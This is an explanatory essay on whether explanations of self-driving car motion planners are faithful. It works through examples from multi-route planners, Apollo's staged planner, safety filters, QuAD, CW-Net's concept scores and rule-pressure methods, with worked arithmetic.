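The box example behaves the same way. If we multiply y² by 2.5, the local minimum on the left disappears, and descent from 0.5 ends on the right, at about −0.66. Under the old weight, the left side already had the higher objective value, but the solver could get stuck in the local minimum there. An engineer who saw the car change sides might wrongly conclude that the old weight had given the left side the lower objective value.

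### Planners that try several routes

One remedy is to start the solver from several initial trajectories and compare the results. Two trajectories belong to the same class if one can be bent into the other without passing through an obstacle. *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that an ordinary solver of this kind stays in the class where it started. The paper's planner for ships instead solves one problem for each combination of passing sides and takes the result with the lowest objective value. Because it compares left with right, "this side had a lower objective value" can be a faithful explanation.

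de Groot and colleagues measured how much several starts help. In 50 simulated runs through a crowd of 50 pedestrians, they used three planners with the same cost function:

| Planner | Average cost of the trajectories driven | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One starting guess | 2.25 | 9.36 |
| Up to four routes | 1.60 | 6.21 |
| Up to four routes, plus the ordinary solver | 1.05 | 4.67 |

The planners' objectives were identical, so they can't account for these differences. The third planner has an advantage over the second because the ordinary solver sometimes finds a trajectory that the route search missed. But the costs vary widely, and each planner led its robot into different situations, so we can't infer from the averages how often the planner with one starting guess took the wrong route. The averages also leave out the moments when a planner found no valid trajectory.

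In a test with a real robot and five people walking around a room, one of the single-start planners made a detour around two pedestrians because it had not found the path between them. An onlooker would probably have said that the robot was keeping its distance.

With 12 pedestrians, there can be 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of passing sides, although many will be impossible in practice. The planner refines at most four routes besides the ordinary solver's, so saying that the chosen route had the lowest objective value can only mean the lowest among those routes.

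The planner may not choose the lowest-cost route it finds, because it multiplies the cost of the route it is already following by 0.75 before comparing. Suppose the robot is passing someone on the left at a cost of 5.8, and passing on the right would cost 5.0. The planner compares 0.75 × 5.8 = 4.35 with 5.0 and stays on the left. de Groot and colleagues had good reason to add this discount, since without it the robot was indecisive and its solvers failed more often. But the discount is not one of the navigation objectives, so a list of objectives would omit it. The faithful explanation is that the robot was already passing on the left and passing on the right wasn't enough of an improvement.

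The planner in *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2026) has a similar rule. It keeps the previous combination of sides unless the best alternative's cost is lower by more than 20% of the average of the two costs. Costs of 5.8 and 5.0 differ by 0.8, which is less than 20% of their average (1.08), so this planner would also stay on the left.

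The full method solves up to 16 problems to cover every combination of sides for up to four obstacles. For up to eight further obstacles, it fixes the side based on whether the obstacle lies to the left or right of the vehicle's heading, without comparing costs. The method also accepts a solution that satisfies the constraints without checking that it is a local minimum, so the cost it records for a combination may be higher than necessary.

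To save computing time, Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to propose one combination. Their faster planner solves only that proposal and the previous combination, then applies the same 20% rule. They tried several networks while keeping the objective function, constraints and selection rule the same, so comparing the results is a good test of what the proposals decide.

In one simulated scene, the vehicle had to drive around three pairs of obstacles because the 2.6-metre gaps between them were too narrow. The full method arrived after 52.0 seconds, and the planner with the best network after 52.2. A simpler network, which processed each obstacle separately, led the vehicle to the first gap, where it stayed until the test ended at 150 seconds.

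The simpler planner stopped the vehicle because it never considered the open side. The network kept proposing the blocked side, and the previous combination came from an earlier proposal by the same network. The vehicle's clearance would support the explanation that it stopped to keep clear of the obstacles, but the full method had the same objectives and drove around them.

The results were less clear-cut in random traffic. The full method completed 97 of 100 runs, the best network 90, and the simpler ones between 80 and 83. Lee and colleagues accept that a difference of a few runs out of 100 can't show which network is better. The runs were simulated, and the planner knew the exact position and speed of every obstacle.

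### Explaining a plan by planning again

If the search can decide the outcome, an explanation method has to examine the search. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) describes two prototypes that do this. The prototypes answer questions by changing the problem or the planner and then planning again.

One prototype uses a solver that improves a starting guess. When the solver fails to find a trajectory, the user can ask whether the constraints or the starting guess were responsible. To examine the constraints, the prototype solves the problem again with every subset of them. In one example, where a robot couldn't grasp a tap, the prototype reported that the robot could avoid collisions and come within 0.15 metres of the target if the limit on its speed were removed. This is useful, but the number of subsets doubles with each constraint,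 so ten constraints would mean solving 1,024 problems.

The program examines the starting guess by trying random ones until it finds a trajectory. In one example, a robot arm had to move from above a table to below it. The solver failed when it started from a straight line between the two positions, but succeeded with another starting guess. The objectives and constraints stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the starting guess caused the failure. If every attempt fails, the program reports only that the problem is impossible or hard, because repeated failure doesn't prove that no trajectory exists.

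The same prototype also explains why the planner chose trajectory A over a trajectory B that the user draws. If B breaks a constraint, the program looks for a valid trajectory C close to it and prompts the user to confirm that they meant C. It then compares the costs. If A has the lower cost, the program reports that as the reason. Otherwise, it reports that the planner would have needed a starting guess closer to the alternative to find it.

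The second answer avoids the usual mistake of assuming that the planner chose the lowest-cost plan. The first can still mislead. In the box example, a solver that starts at y = 0 passes on the right at a cost of 1.94. If a passenger asks why the car didn't pass on the left, this method will give the lower cost of passing on the right as the reason. The right does have the lower cost, but the solver would have gone right anyway. To detect this, the program would have to check the starting guess even when A has the lower cost.

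The other prototype plans with random samples and improves its path until time runs out. Given ten seconds, it planned a path that took a robot around one side of a table. When Brandão and colleagues asked why the path didn't go around the other side, the program reran the planner for about 30 seconds, until it found a path close to the one they had asked about, and then gave the ten-second limit as the reason.

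One longer run isn't enough to justify that answer. The samples are random, so another ten-second run might also have found the second path. If half of such runs did, chance would be at least as good an explanation as the time limit. The program could check by repeating the ten-second run, as some experts in the survey said they would do.

Three experts complained instead that they weren't told why the second path took longer to find. One wrote that runtime "is usually a symptom, not a cause". A narrow passage, for example, would explain both the delay and the result. The time limit is still relevant, because an operator who can change the limit but not the room may need to know that it affected the result.

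The 29 experts gave the explanations from all these methods a median satisfaction rating of 6 out of 7, and they gave their usual planners a 4 for explaining failures. The comparison is weak because the first rating was for prepared examples and the second was for everyday experience. Satisfaction also measures whether an explanation is plausible rather than faithful. The evidence that these explanations are faithful comes from the repeated planning, and it is stronger for the arm under the table than for the ten-second limit.

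### Choosing the path first and the speed second

A planner that works in stages can also reach a decision that no single comparison of objectives produced. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018) describes a planner that chooses the shape of the path first and the speed along it second, and may then repeat both. Working in stages saves a lot of computing. With 100 possible paths and 100 possible speed profiles, the planner considers 100 of each instead of all 10,000 combinations.

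The path stage has costs for smoothness, obstacles and distance from the lane's guidance line. The speed stage has costs for deviating from a reference speed, for acceleration and jerk, and for being near obstacles. Neither stage directly weighs a wider path against a lower speed.

The developers illustrate this with a car driving at 10 m/s towards an oncoming obstacle that is also moving at 10 m/s:

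1. The path stage assumes that the car will keep its last planned speed of 10 m/s. The two would then meet 40 metres ahead, so the stage plans to move right at that point.
2. The speed stage takes this path and slows the car to 5 m/s for the encounter.
3. Because the car is now slower, the two will meet at 30 metres. The path stage moves the sideways manoeuvre to that point.
4. The speed stage no longer needs to slow the car at 40 metres, so the car can accelerate there.

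The final trajectory slows down, moves over at 30 metres and then speeds up, much as a person might drive. It is reasonable to say that the planner slowed and moved right to keep clear of the oncoming obstacle, but it would be false to say that it decided slowing down was better than moving farther over, because no stage of the planner compared those two options.

In other cases, the stages can miss the best combination. The developers acknowledge that this is possible when obstacles move. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that both stages use the same total cost and that there are only two paths and two speeds:

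| | 10 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Wide path | 3 | 4 |
| Narrow path | 5 | 2 |

If the last plan was to drive at 10 m/s, the path stage chooses the wide path, which has a cost of 3 at that speed, over the narrow path, which has a cost of 5. The speed stage then keeps 10 m/s because slowing to 5 m/s on the wide path would raise the cost to 4. Repeating the stages changes nothing, although the narrow path at 5 m/s has a cost of only 2. The same stages would have found that combination if the last plan had been to drive at 5 m/s, so the previous speed acts like a starting guess.

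An explanation of Apollo's planner can also be unfaithful if it relies only on the last cost function applied. The planner finds a rough path with a grid search, and a solver then smooths it. The solver's cost function has terms for smoothness and distance from the rough path, but none for obstacles, which only set the limits within which the path must stay. Clearance may already have determined which side the car took in the grid search, so a faithful explanation has to include that search.

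Some decisions come even earlier, such as which obstacles the path stage considers. It includes slow and oncoming obstacles but ignores other fast traffic, because the developers prefer to handle that traffic by changing lanes. If the car doesn't edge away from a fast vehicle ahead, the reason is this rule, not a low weight on clearance.

### When a safety filter changes the command

Even if a planner finds the trajectory that best meets its objectives, the car may not follow it. A safety filter checks each command before the car carries it out and replaces any that are unsafe. Zheng and colleagues describe a common design in which the filter chooses the safe command nearest to the original.

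Suppose the planner outputs an acceleration of +1 m/s², but the filter allows at most −2 m/s². The nearest allowed value is −2, so the car brakes at 2 m/s². The filter finds the acceleration u that minimizes (u − 1)² subject to u ≤ −2.

The limit of −2 could come about as follows. A car is driving at 15 m/s behind another at 11 m/s, and its filter requires a gap of 1.5 seconds, or 22.5 metres. The actual gap is 23.5 metres, which leaves a margin of one metre. The filter lets this margin shrink by at most its own size each second, here 1 m/s. The actual gap is shrinking at 4 m/s, so the required gap has to shrink at 3 m/s or more. Since the required gap is 1.5 times the speed, the car has to slow down by at least 2 m/s every second.

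Such a rule, called a control barrier function, limits how quickly a car can approach the edge of the safe region, so the filter may act well before a collision is close.

The planner's objectives don't explain the braking. The planner would have output +1 m/s² whether speed or comfort had decided the choice, and the filter would have changed a command of +1, 0 or −1.9 to −2. If the planner had output −3, the filter would have passed it unchanged. "The car braked gently for the passengers' comfort" would also be wrong. The car braked at 2 m/s² rather than 4 because −2 was the closest acceleration to the planner's command that satisfied the filter.

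The planner commanded the car to speed up, and the filter changed that command to braking. Explaining the braking by the planner's clearance objective would be wrong, though it would sound plausible because the car braked behind another vehicle. An investigator can discover the change only if the car records the command both before and after the filter. If it records only the final command, the planner will appear to have braked, and an engineer might leave its weights unchanged when they need correcting.

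When a command includes both steering and acceleration, "nearest" also depends on how the filter weighs a change in steering against a change in braking. Engineers choose this scale, and their choice can determine whether the car mostly steers or mostly brakes. Weights in a cost function raise the same problem, but this scale is outside the planner's objectives.

Zheng and colleagues consider this kind of filter highly interpretable because moving to the nearest safe point is easy to understand. That is true of a single command, but the effects over a longer period are harder to foresee because the filter is "unaware of the long-term effects" of its changes. In their simulation, a car with a neural-network controller followed another car for 20 seconds and should have settled at 16 m/s. Adding the filter to the finished network made the car follow less well.

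They improved the car's driving by including a safety filter while training the network, so that the network could adapt to the filter's corrections. This complicates the explanation. When a filter is added only after training, the difference between the network's command and the filtered command shows what the filter changed at that moment. After joint training, the filter has also influenced the network's command, so comparing the two no longer reveals all of the filter's influence.

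## Learned planners that decide through named costs or concepts

A neural network that plans a car's path chooses it through a long calculation with learned numbers, almost none of which has a name, so an investigator can't print out a table of weighted terms as with older planners. Some designers have therefore built networks whose choice has to pass through a few quantities that people can name, such as the probability of a collision or how close the car is to a cyclist. They hope to get a planner that learns from human driving but can still be examined like the older ones. Whether this succeeds depends largely on where the named quantities enter the calculation, because some planners display quantities that they never use to choose a path.

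### Detections beside a learned cost

In *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021) feed ten lidar scans and a detailed map into a single network. The network outputs boxes around other vehicles and predicts where each will go. It also outputs a cost volume, a stack of maps that give a cost for every position the car could occupy at each future moment. The planner then samples trajectories that a car could physically drive, adds up the costs of the positions along each one, and takes the trajectory with the lowest total.

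The planner's network first turns the lidar scans and the map into a shared set of features. One branch turns those features into boxes around objects, and another turns them into costs, so the planner doesn't use the boxes to compute the costs. An engineer who sees a box around a van will naturally explain a swerve by the van, but deleting that box from the output would change neither the costs nor the trajectory.

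The boxes are still useful to the engineer, because training the network to detect vehicles shapes the features that both branches use. Zeng and colleagues added this training partly because human trajectories cover so little of the map that the network learns slowly from them alone. If the van's box is missing, the costs around the van may well be wrong too, so the engineer has a reason to check the cost map. She should base her explanation on the map.

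The map has no named parts, though. There were no correct costs for individual positions to train on, so training only pushes the total cost of the human driver's trajectory below the totals for other trajectories. A high cost beside the van might come from the van, the kerb, or where people usually drive on such streets.

An engineer can at least find out when and where a rejected trajectory had a high cost. Suppose the chosen trajectory has costs of 4, 5, 6 and 5 at four moments, half a second apart, while the rejected one has costs of 3, 4, 41 and 5. The totals are 20 and 53, and the rejected trajectory loses because of its cost at the third moment. "It would have been in a bad place in a second and a half" is a faithful explanation, but the engineer would have to guess what was bad about the place.

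### Named costs over learned occupancy

Three of the Neural Motion Planner's developers later worked on another planner, QuAD. In *QuAD*, Biswas, Casas and colleagues (2024) say that the earlier design's auxiliary outputs can't explain the planner's decisions, because the planner doesn't use them when it drives.

QuAD first generates candidate trajectories that follow the lanes on the map and run five seconds into the future. For each candidate, the planner queries a network at points inside and just around the car's future outline. The network returns the probability that a road user will occupy each point at that moment. The planner computes a set of named costs from these probabilities and the shape of the trajectory.

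QuAD combines these costs in a weighted sum, as the older planners do, but a neural network supplies some of the terms. The collision cost and two buffer costs depend on other road users, unlike the costs for comfort, traffic rules and progress. One buffer cost penalizes being too close to someone ahead or behind, and the other penalizes staying close beside someone. Because the costs are summed, an engineer could break down a choice between two candidates exactly, as in the example with the cyclist.

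A reader of the explanation still has to know what each cost's name covers. For the collision cost, the planner takes the highest collision probability inside the car's outline at each time step and then forms running totals, so an early collision counts for more than a late one. Suppose there are three time steps and the planner adds up the running totals. A route with a collision probability of 0.3 at the first step and zero afterwards has running totals of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, so its cost is 0.9. If the same 0.3 comes at the last step instead, the cost is 0.3. The first route's collision cost is three times as high, but an explanation that it was three times as likely to hit something would be false.

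QuAD also doesn't identify objects such as cyclists. It leaves out object detection because a detector has to decide whether each object exists, and the planner then gets no information about anything that fell just below the threshold. QuAD's network predicts only the probability that something will occupy a given spot at a given time. "The car slowed to keep clear of the cyclist" is therefore not a faithful explanation, because the planner never identified a cyclist. A faithful explanation would be "The car slowed because something would probably be in that spot in two seconds."

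Biswas and colleagues learn the weights from human driving. They first train the occupancy network, then freeze it and adjust the weights until an expert's trajectory has a lower cost than the alternatives. Freezing the network matters for the explanations because, if it kept learning while the planner was trained to imitate the expert, its probabilities could drift toward whatever values made imitation easier. They might then no longer measure occupancy, although the costs would keep their names.

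In about 200 difficult highway scenarios in the developers' own simulator, QuAD had a goal success rate of 84.7%, compared with 51.6% for the Neural Motion Planner and 91.6% for the expert. So a planner can use named costs and drive well, but QuAD and the Neural Motion Planner differ in too many other ways to attribute QuAD's higher success rate to its named costs.

### One learned cost for each trajectory

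The planner in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, from October 2026, also scores a set of drivable candidates, but no part of its cost stands for a named quantity such as clearance, speed or comfort. For each candidate, a small network computes a cost at every time step under each of several scene modes, which are learned guesses about how the traffic as a whole will develop. Each cost lies between a fixed minimum and maximum.

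Training does use named quantities. It requires each candidate trajectory to have a higher cost than the human driver's, by a margin that grows with the distance between the two and rises sharply if the candidate hits something or leaves the road. In the finished planner, a high cost may therefore reflect a likely collision or just an unusual way of driving, and the single number the planner outputs doesn't show which.

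The planner predicts the path of every road user in every scene mode. As explanations, these paths have the same weakness as the boxes in the Neural Motion Planner, because the part that computes the cost does not read them. It reads a compressed summary of the scene mode, and the paths come from a separate output.

The rule that combines the modes is easier to explain because people wrote it. For the first part of the plan, the planner uses the worst cost across all modes. After that, it uses the average cost, weighted by each mode's probability. Suppose a cyclist has a 0.1 probability of swerving, and a candidate plan costs 8 if she swerves and 1 if she rides straight on. The candidate's cost is then 8 early in the plan and 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 later. "The car slowed in case she swerved" may therefore explain how the planner handles the next second better than how it handles the seconds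 after that. Even for the next second, the explanation holds only if someone has checked that the high-cost mode is the one in which she swerves.

The chosen trajectory may not be one that the planner scored. The planner groups similar candidate manoeuvres and blends each group into a single trajectory, giving lower-cost candidates more weight. If two candidates in a group cost 1.0 and 2.1, the formula can give them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the first brakes at 2 m/s² and the second doesn't brake, the blend brakes at 1.5 m/s². The planner never computes the blend's own cost. It averages the candidates' costs with the same weights, which gives about 1.28 here, and picks the group with the lowest average. The explanation "this trajectory had the lowest cost" is then strictly untrue. A faithful explanation is that the candidates in the blend had the lowest weighted average cost.

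Reasons supplied by an outside program, such as a traffic rule monitor, remain identifiable until the planner decides. The program can attach a penalty between 0 and 1 to any part of a candidate trajectory, and the planner moves the learned cost that fraction of the way toward the maximum. On a scale from 0 to 10, a penalty of 0.8 raises a learned cost of 2 to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4. If the car records the cost before and after this step, an investigator can show that a red light ruled out a trajectory to which the network had given a low cost. These records can't show the effect of any individual reason the network learned by itself.

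### How CW-Net works

CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) uses named situations instead of named costs. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional published it in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described an earlier version in a November 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*.

They started with a planner that had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. It chooses in four steps:

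1. A generator produces 146 candidate trajectories.
2. An encoder condenses the record of the surroundings into a list of numbers.
3. A second encoder combines that list with each candidate, which gives every candidate its own list of numbers.
4. A reward layer turns each candidate's list into a single number, which is higher the more the candidate resembles human driving. The planner takes the candidate with the highest reward.

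CW-Net replaces the last step. A concept classifier, C, turns the list zᵢ for candidate i into scores for concepts such as "Close to another vehicle", "Approaching stopped vehicle" and "Close to cyclist". A new reward layer, R′, then computes the reward from the concept scores alone:

r′ᵢ = R′(C(zᵢ))

The planner again takes the highest reward, and a screen in the car shows the concept scores of the chosen candidate as percentages.

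The generator and both encoders stay frozen during training. The classifier learns from labelled scenes, and the reward layer learns to pick the same candidates as the original planner. For the published version, the researchers used 130 million examples with several labelled concepts in each scene, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

CW-Net keeps parts of the original planner frozen but replaces the layer that makes the choice, so its explanations are about a new planner that imitates the old one. Where the two would choose differently, the concept scores can explain only the new planner's choice. MIT News also writes that CW-Net explains the planner without altering the original model, but this is true only of the frozen parts.

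The imitation seems to be good. The preprint reports that the two planners' scores differ by less than 1% on every measure in simulated driving on nuPlan. Tomov (2026), a Motional researcher and one of the paper's senior authors, gives the same figure for the published work in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*. These scores are averages over many scenes, so the planners could still disagree in particular scenes without changing them much.

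The concept classifier is much weaker. In the 2024 preprint, its average accuracy on new data was 54%, with a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. It therefore detected most instances of the concepts, but on average about three in four of its detections were wrong. The published system may do better, but The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* mentions that its validation results still contain classification errors.

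Such errors don't make the explanations unfaithful, just as mislabelling a signpost as a cyclist didn't in the earlier example. But a passenger who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" may look for a vehicle that isn't there.

### Three stops on a test track

Kenny and colleagues ran CW-Net in a real car, with an experienced safety driver, on a closed course and a private lot. In three situations, the driver's idea of why the car stopped differed from the reason the concept scores indicated.

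In the first case, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the score for "Close to another vehicle" was high, and there were parked cars nearby. When he moved the car away from them and switched self-driving on again, the score fell and the car drove off.

This is decent evidence that the parked cars mattered, although moving the self-driving car also changed its position relative to everything else, including the zone. Moving the parked cars would have been a cleaner test. The result is not evidence for CW-Net's central claim, because the researchers used a different version of the network, in which the concept classifier runs in parallel with the reward layer. The reward in that version doesn't depend on the concept scores, so the score was a useful hint about the stop but played no part in producing it. A footnote in the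 preprint states that this version is parallel and may be less faithful.

The second situation did use the main design. The car stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. But the score for "Approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. The concept score and the speed also followed almost the same course, with distances of 1.12 and 1.6 from the first run, while random events differed by more than 200 on average.

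So the planner didn't need the cone to stop. Kenny and colleagues conclude that it had "hallucinated" a stopped vehicle, and they call the explanation causally faithful even though the vehicle didn't exist. The test doesn't establish that the planner hallucinated a vehicle. CW-Net computes its concept scores from the scene and the candidate trajectory together. People presumably slowed down in the training scenes with that label, so a candidate that slows down may get a high score partly for that reason. The score might then have meant "this is how people drive behind a stopped vehicle" rather than "there is a stopped vehicle", and removing the cone can't show which. Recomputing the rewards with that one score set to a low value would at least show whether the planner needed the high score to choose the stop.

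In the third situation, the car stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the score for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to switch self-driving on at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that perception had detected the cyclist but that the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists. The planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit her, and the car's built-in rule-based system had overridden it and stopped the car.

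MIT News credits the concept scores with revealing that the planner wasn't set up to detect cyclists. The scores gave a warning that the driver was right to act on, but it took later analysis to find the cause. In their conclusion, Kenny and colleagues suggest that the training data may have had too few cyclists or that the training method was ineffective. If the planner had no inputs for cyclists, training on more scenes with cyclists would hardly have helped, so an engineer who had only the low score could have spent weeks on the wrong repair.

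### What "causally faithful" covers

The preprint argues that the decision depends on the concept scores because the reward layer computes its rewards from those scores alone. This much is correct, since two candidates with identical concept scores must get identical rewards, whatever else distinguishes them. Neither the Neural Motion Planner's boxes nor commentary from a separate language model has this connection to the planner's choice.

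Tomov states the claim more strongly. If the car brakes, he writes, "it's because a given concept triggered it", and the car can name the concept. His own account of the cyclist contradicts this a few paragraphs later, because there a backup system braked the car. The guarantee covers only the choice among the candidates. If the generator never proposes a path around an obstacle, the concept scores won't show that. If the encoders drop a piece of information, as happened with the cyclist, the concepts can't restore it. The test car also used CW-Net's trajectory only as a rough guide. Another program converted it into limits on where the car could be at each moment, and a conventional planner computed the final trajectory within those limits. That planner may have affected how gently the car braked more than any concept did.

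Kenny is more careful in an MIT News quote, saying that the design "provides certain guarantees around the explanations", which allows for all of these exceptions.

Even within the guarantee, a list of scores isn't yet an explanation of the choice. Suppose the screen shows "Close to another vehicle" at 72% and "Approaching stopped vehicle" at 35%. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the reward be a weighted sum of these probabilities, with weights of 1 and 2, and let there be only two candidates:

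| Candidate | Close to another vehicle | Approaching stopped vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.42 |
| Drive on | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

The score for being close to another vehicle is the same for both candidates, so it adds nothing to the difference of 0.60. The planner chose to stop because of the other concept. Most people would still say the car stopped because it was close to another vehicle, since that score is the highest on the screen. A display that shows only the chosen candidate's scores can't reveal the actual reason. It would have to show how the scores differ from those of an alternative and how much each difference changes the reward layer's output.

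The concept names are sometimes uninformative. The preprint's concepts include LEFT and STOPPED. If the reward layer prefers a candidate because its STOPPED score is high, then "it chose this because of STOPPED" is causally faithful, but it doesn't explain to a passenger why the car isn't moving.

### What a concept score can carry

The reward layer takes numeric concept scores as input, and a score can contain information that its label doesn't describe. Researchers who study such networks call it concept leakage when a later layer uses that information.

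The percentages on the screen make leakage hard to notice. As the preprint describes the design, the classifier produces a raw score for each concept, the reward layer works from the raw scores, and a separate step converts them into probabilities. For a concept that is either present or absent, the usual conversion between a probability p and a raw score is ln(p/(1 − p)):

| Probability | Raw score |
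|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.91 |
| 1% | −4.60 |
| 50% | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.41 |

A rise from 0.1% to 1% changes the raw score by 2.31, more than five times the 0.41 change from a rise from 50% to 60%. On the screen, though, only the second rise looks important.

Suppose the car is on an empty road with no cyclist. One candidate stays in its lane and has a "Close to cyclist" probability of 0.1%. Another drifts toward the edge of the road and has a probability of 1%. If the reward layer subtracts the raw score (the logit), the first candidate has an advantage of 2.31, which may be enough to decide the choice. If so, the cyclist score is keeping the car in its lane. Training on labels does little to prevent this, because both probabilities are correctly close to zero and the standard penalty, −ln(1 − p), is only 0.001 for the first candidate and 0.010 for the second. An engineer who saw "Close to cyclist: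 1%" would conclude that this score had played no part in the decision.

The same arithmetic affects how to interpret the cyclist test. A score below 1% correctly suggested that the planner hadn't recognized the cyclist, but a percentage near zero doesn't show that the reward layer ignored the score.

CW-Net's training may encourage leakage, because Kenny and colleagues train the classifier and the reward layer together. QuAD's developers, by contrast, froze the occupancy network before they trained the planner to imitate a driver. If errors in imitating the original planner also adjust CW-Net's classifier, as is normal in joint training, then training can reduce those errors by encoding useful driving information in the classifier's scores wherever the labels allow it. Preventing imitation errors from adjusting the classifier would remove this incentive but not the possibility of leakage,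 because a classifier trained only on labels can still give different scores to two scenes with the same label.

The preprint's results are at least compatible with a good deal of leakage. A classifier with a precision of 23% gives the reward layer very unreliable information about the situation, yet the car drove almost exactly as it had with the original layer. If the reward layer had used only what the labels name, the driving would probably have been worse. The labels also describe types of scene, and all 146 candidates belong to the same scene. The reward layer couldn't choose between candidates if their scores were all the same, so its choice must depend on differences between them that the scene's label doesn't determine.

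A concept's score can reasonably differ between candidates. It makes sense for "Approaching stopped vehicle" to be higher for a candidate that drives up to the vehicle than for one that changes lanes. The reward layer could also be choosing largely through concepts like LEFT and STOPPED, which describe the candidate itself. That would involve less leakage, but the choice would then depend largely on the least informative concepts on the list.

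Two experiments would separate these possibilities. The first would round every concept score to yes or no before passing it to the reward layer. If the car still drives well, its decisions don't depend on small differences hidden in the scores. The second would train another CW-Net with randomly shuffled labels, so that its concepts mean nothing. If that network also drives within 1% of the original planner, then good driving is no evidence that the decisions rely on the named concepts. The second experiment seems more informative, because rounding could make the driving worse just by discarding the classifier's uncertainty about whether a concept applies.

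Kenny and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They write that CW-Net can explain a stop by the scene's resemblance to training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but can't explain why the network treats those scenes as similar. Their earlier method compared a situation with particular examples instead of general types, and they suggest combining the two methods. Showing the examples would help an engineer notice that the network had matched scenes because of a bend or a shadow, but the scores could still carry other information.

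### What the online studies measured

In the preprint, Kenny and colleagues tested whether the explanations help people other than one safety driver by recreating the three situations online for 120 participants. One group saw CW-Net's explanation, and the other saw a generic one of similar difficulty. Participants then rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken first idea. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a large effect.

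The explanations changed people's minds in the direction that the track tests supported. But hearing a second reason for a stop is likely to make people less sure of the first, so an invented explanation might have lowered the ratings just as much. The study had no group that received one. Its result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's notion of plausibility, and any evidence for faithfulness comes from the network's design and the track tests.

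The published paper has different studies. According to The Rundown, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people, and another, on situational awareness, analysed 99 participants and compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers report that the explanations improved people's predictions of what the vehicle would do, including during surprising events. Prediction is a better measure than agreement with a mistaken idea, because a prediction can turn out to be wrong.

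The Rundown also notes that a person was driving during the public-road recordings for the 99-participant study. If the participants were predicting the motion in those recordings, the concept scores can't have caused that motion. "Approaching stopped vehicle" helps people predict braking whether a person or the planner is driving. The improvement would then show that the concepts are informative about traffic, which is useful to a safety driver, but not whether the concepts produced any of the planner's decisions.

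## Explanations computed beside or after the decision

Some explanations that name objectives are produced by a program that doesn't affect which trajectory the planner chooses. The program may run beside the planner, as in the parallel version of CW-Net, or work afterwards from a recording. Both kinds of explanation are post-hoc. They can be informative about the driving, but they may depend on things other than what produced the decision.

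### Rule pressure

Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, present a planner that reports the "pressure" of six driving rules with every trajectory. Their Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner, from September 2026, is a version of Diffusion Planner, the neural network in Look's comparison. A diffusion planner starts with random numbers and turns them into a trajectory in several steps, which it learns from recorded human driving. Ye and colleagues trained the network further with a cost for each rule:

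| Rule | What raises its cost | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | too small a gap to another road user | 2.5 |
| Lane | crossing the edge of the route | 0.8 |
| Speed | exceeding the speed limit | 0.8 |
| Kinematics | excessive acceleration, braking or steering | 0.5 |
| Comfort | high jerk or abrupt steering changes | 0.8 |
| Goal | too little progress along the route | 1.5 |

This training minimizes the error in imitating human drivers plus 0.004 times the weighted sum of the rule costs. The trained planner does not evaluate any of the rule costs when it drives.

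On nuPlan's hard test scenes with reactive traffic, the planner's collision score was 92.1 after further training with the rules, compared with 88.4 after the same training without them. This supports the claim that the rules changed the planner's driving on average, but it doesn't show which rule, if any, changed a particular trajectory.

The pressures are meant to show that. For a finished trajectory X, stored as D numbers, Ye and colleagues first measure how steeply the cost Jᵢ of rule i would change if the trajectory changed slightly:

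gᵢ = √(‖∇Jᵢ(X)‖² / D)

They then divide by a typical value for that rule, κᵢ, and compress large values:

Aᵢ = ln(1 + gᵢ/κᵢ)

Each penalty is close to zero while the trajectory obeys the rule and grows with the square of the violation. At 1 m/s above the speed limit, the speed penalty is 1 and its slope is 2. At 2 m/s above, both are 4. Below the limit, both are practically zero. A high pressure therefore means the finished trajectory still breaks the rule.

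When a car is closing on a cyclist at 4 m/s, the collision rule requires a gap of 0.5 + 0.8 × 4 + 4²/8 = 5.7 metres. A trajectory that brakes early and keeps a 6-metre gap has almost no collision pressure, while one that brakes late and leaves 4.7 metres has a lot. A passenger who took the pressure as the reason for braking would conclude that the collision rule mattered only for the trajectory that broke it.

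Gradients would be more informative in a planner that minimizes its costs while driving. In the earlier box example, the solver stopped 1.30 metres to the left because the slopes of the two terms, +2.6 and −2.6, cancel there. The Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner doesn't search for such a point, so its gradients needn't cancel.

The gradients also depend only on the trajectory and the scene, which makes rule pressure a kind of score claim. If a human driver and the planner produced the same trajectory in the same scene, the formula would give both the same pressures, regardless of how each chose it.

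The top rule isn't necessarily the one with the most influence in training either, because the pressures leave out the training weights. If the collision gradient is three times its typical value and the comfort gradient is seven times its own, the pressures are ln 4 = 1.39 and ln 8 = 2.08. Comfort ranks first, although collision's training weight was about three times comfort's.

Computing the gradients while driving would raise the planning time from 251 to 465 milliseconds per step. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the pressures from the finished trajectory, the scene and the planner's internal features. The network adds no measurable delay and doesn't alter the trajectory. Across three sets of test scenes, the rank correlation between its predictions and the gradients was 0.54 to 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Its top rule matched the gradients'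 top rule in about 71% of steps.

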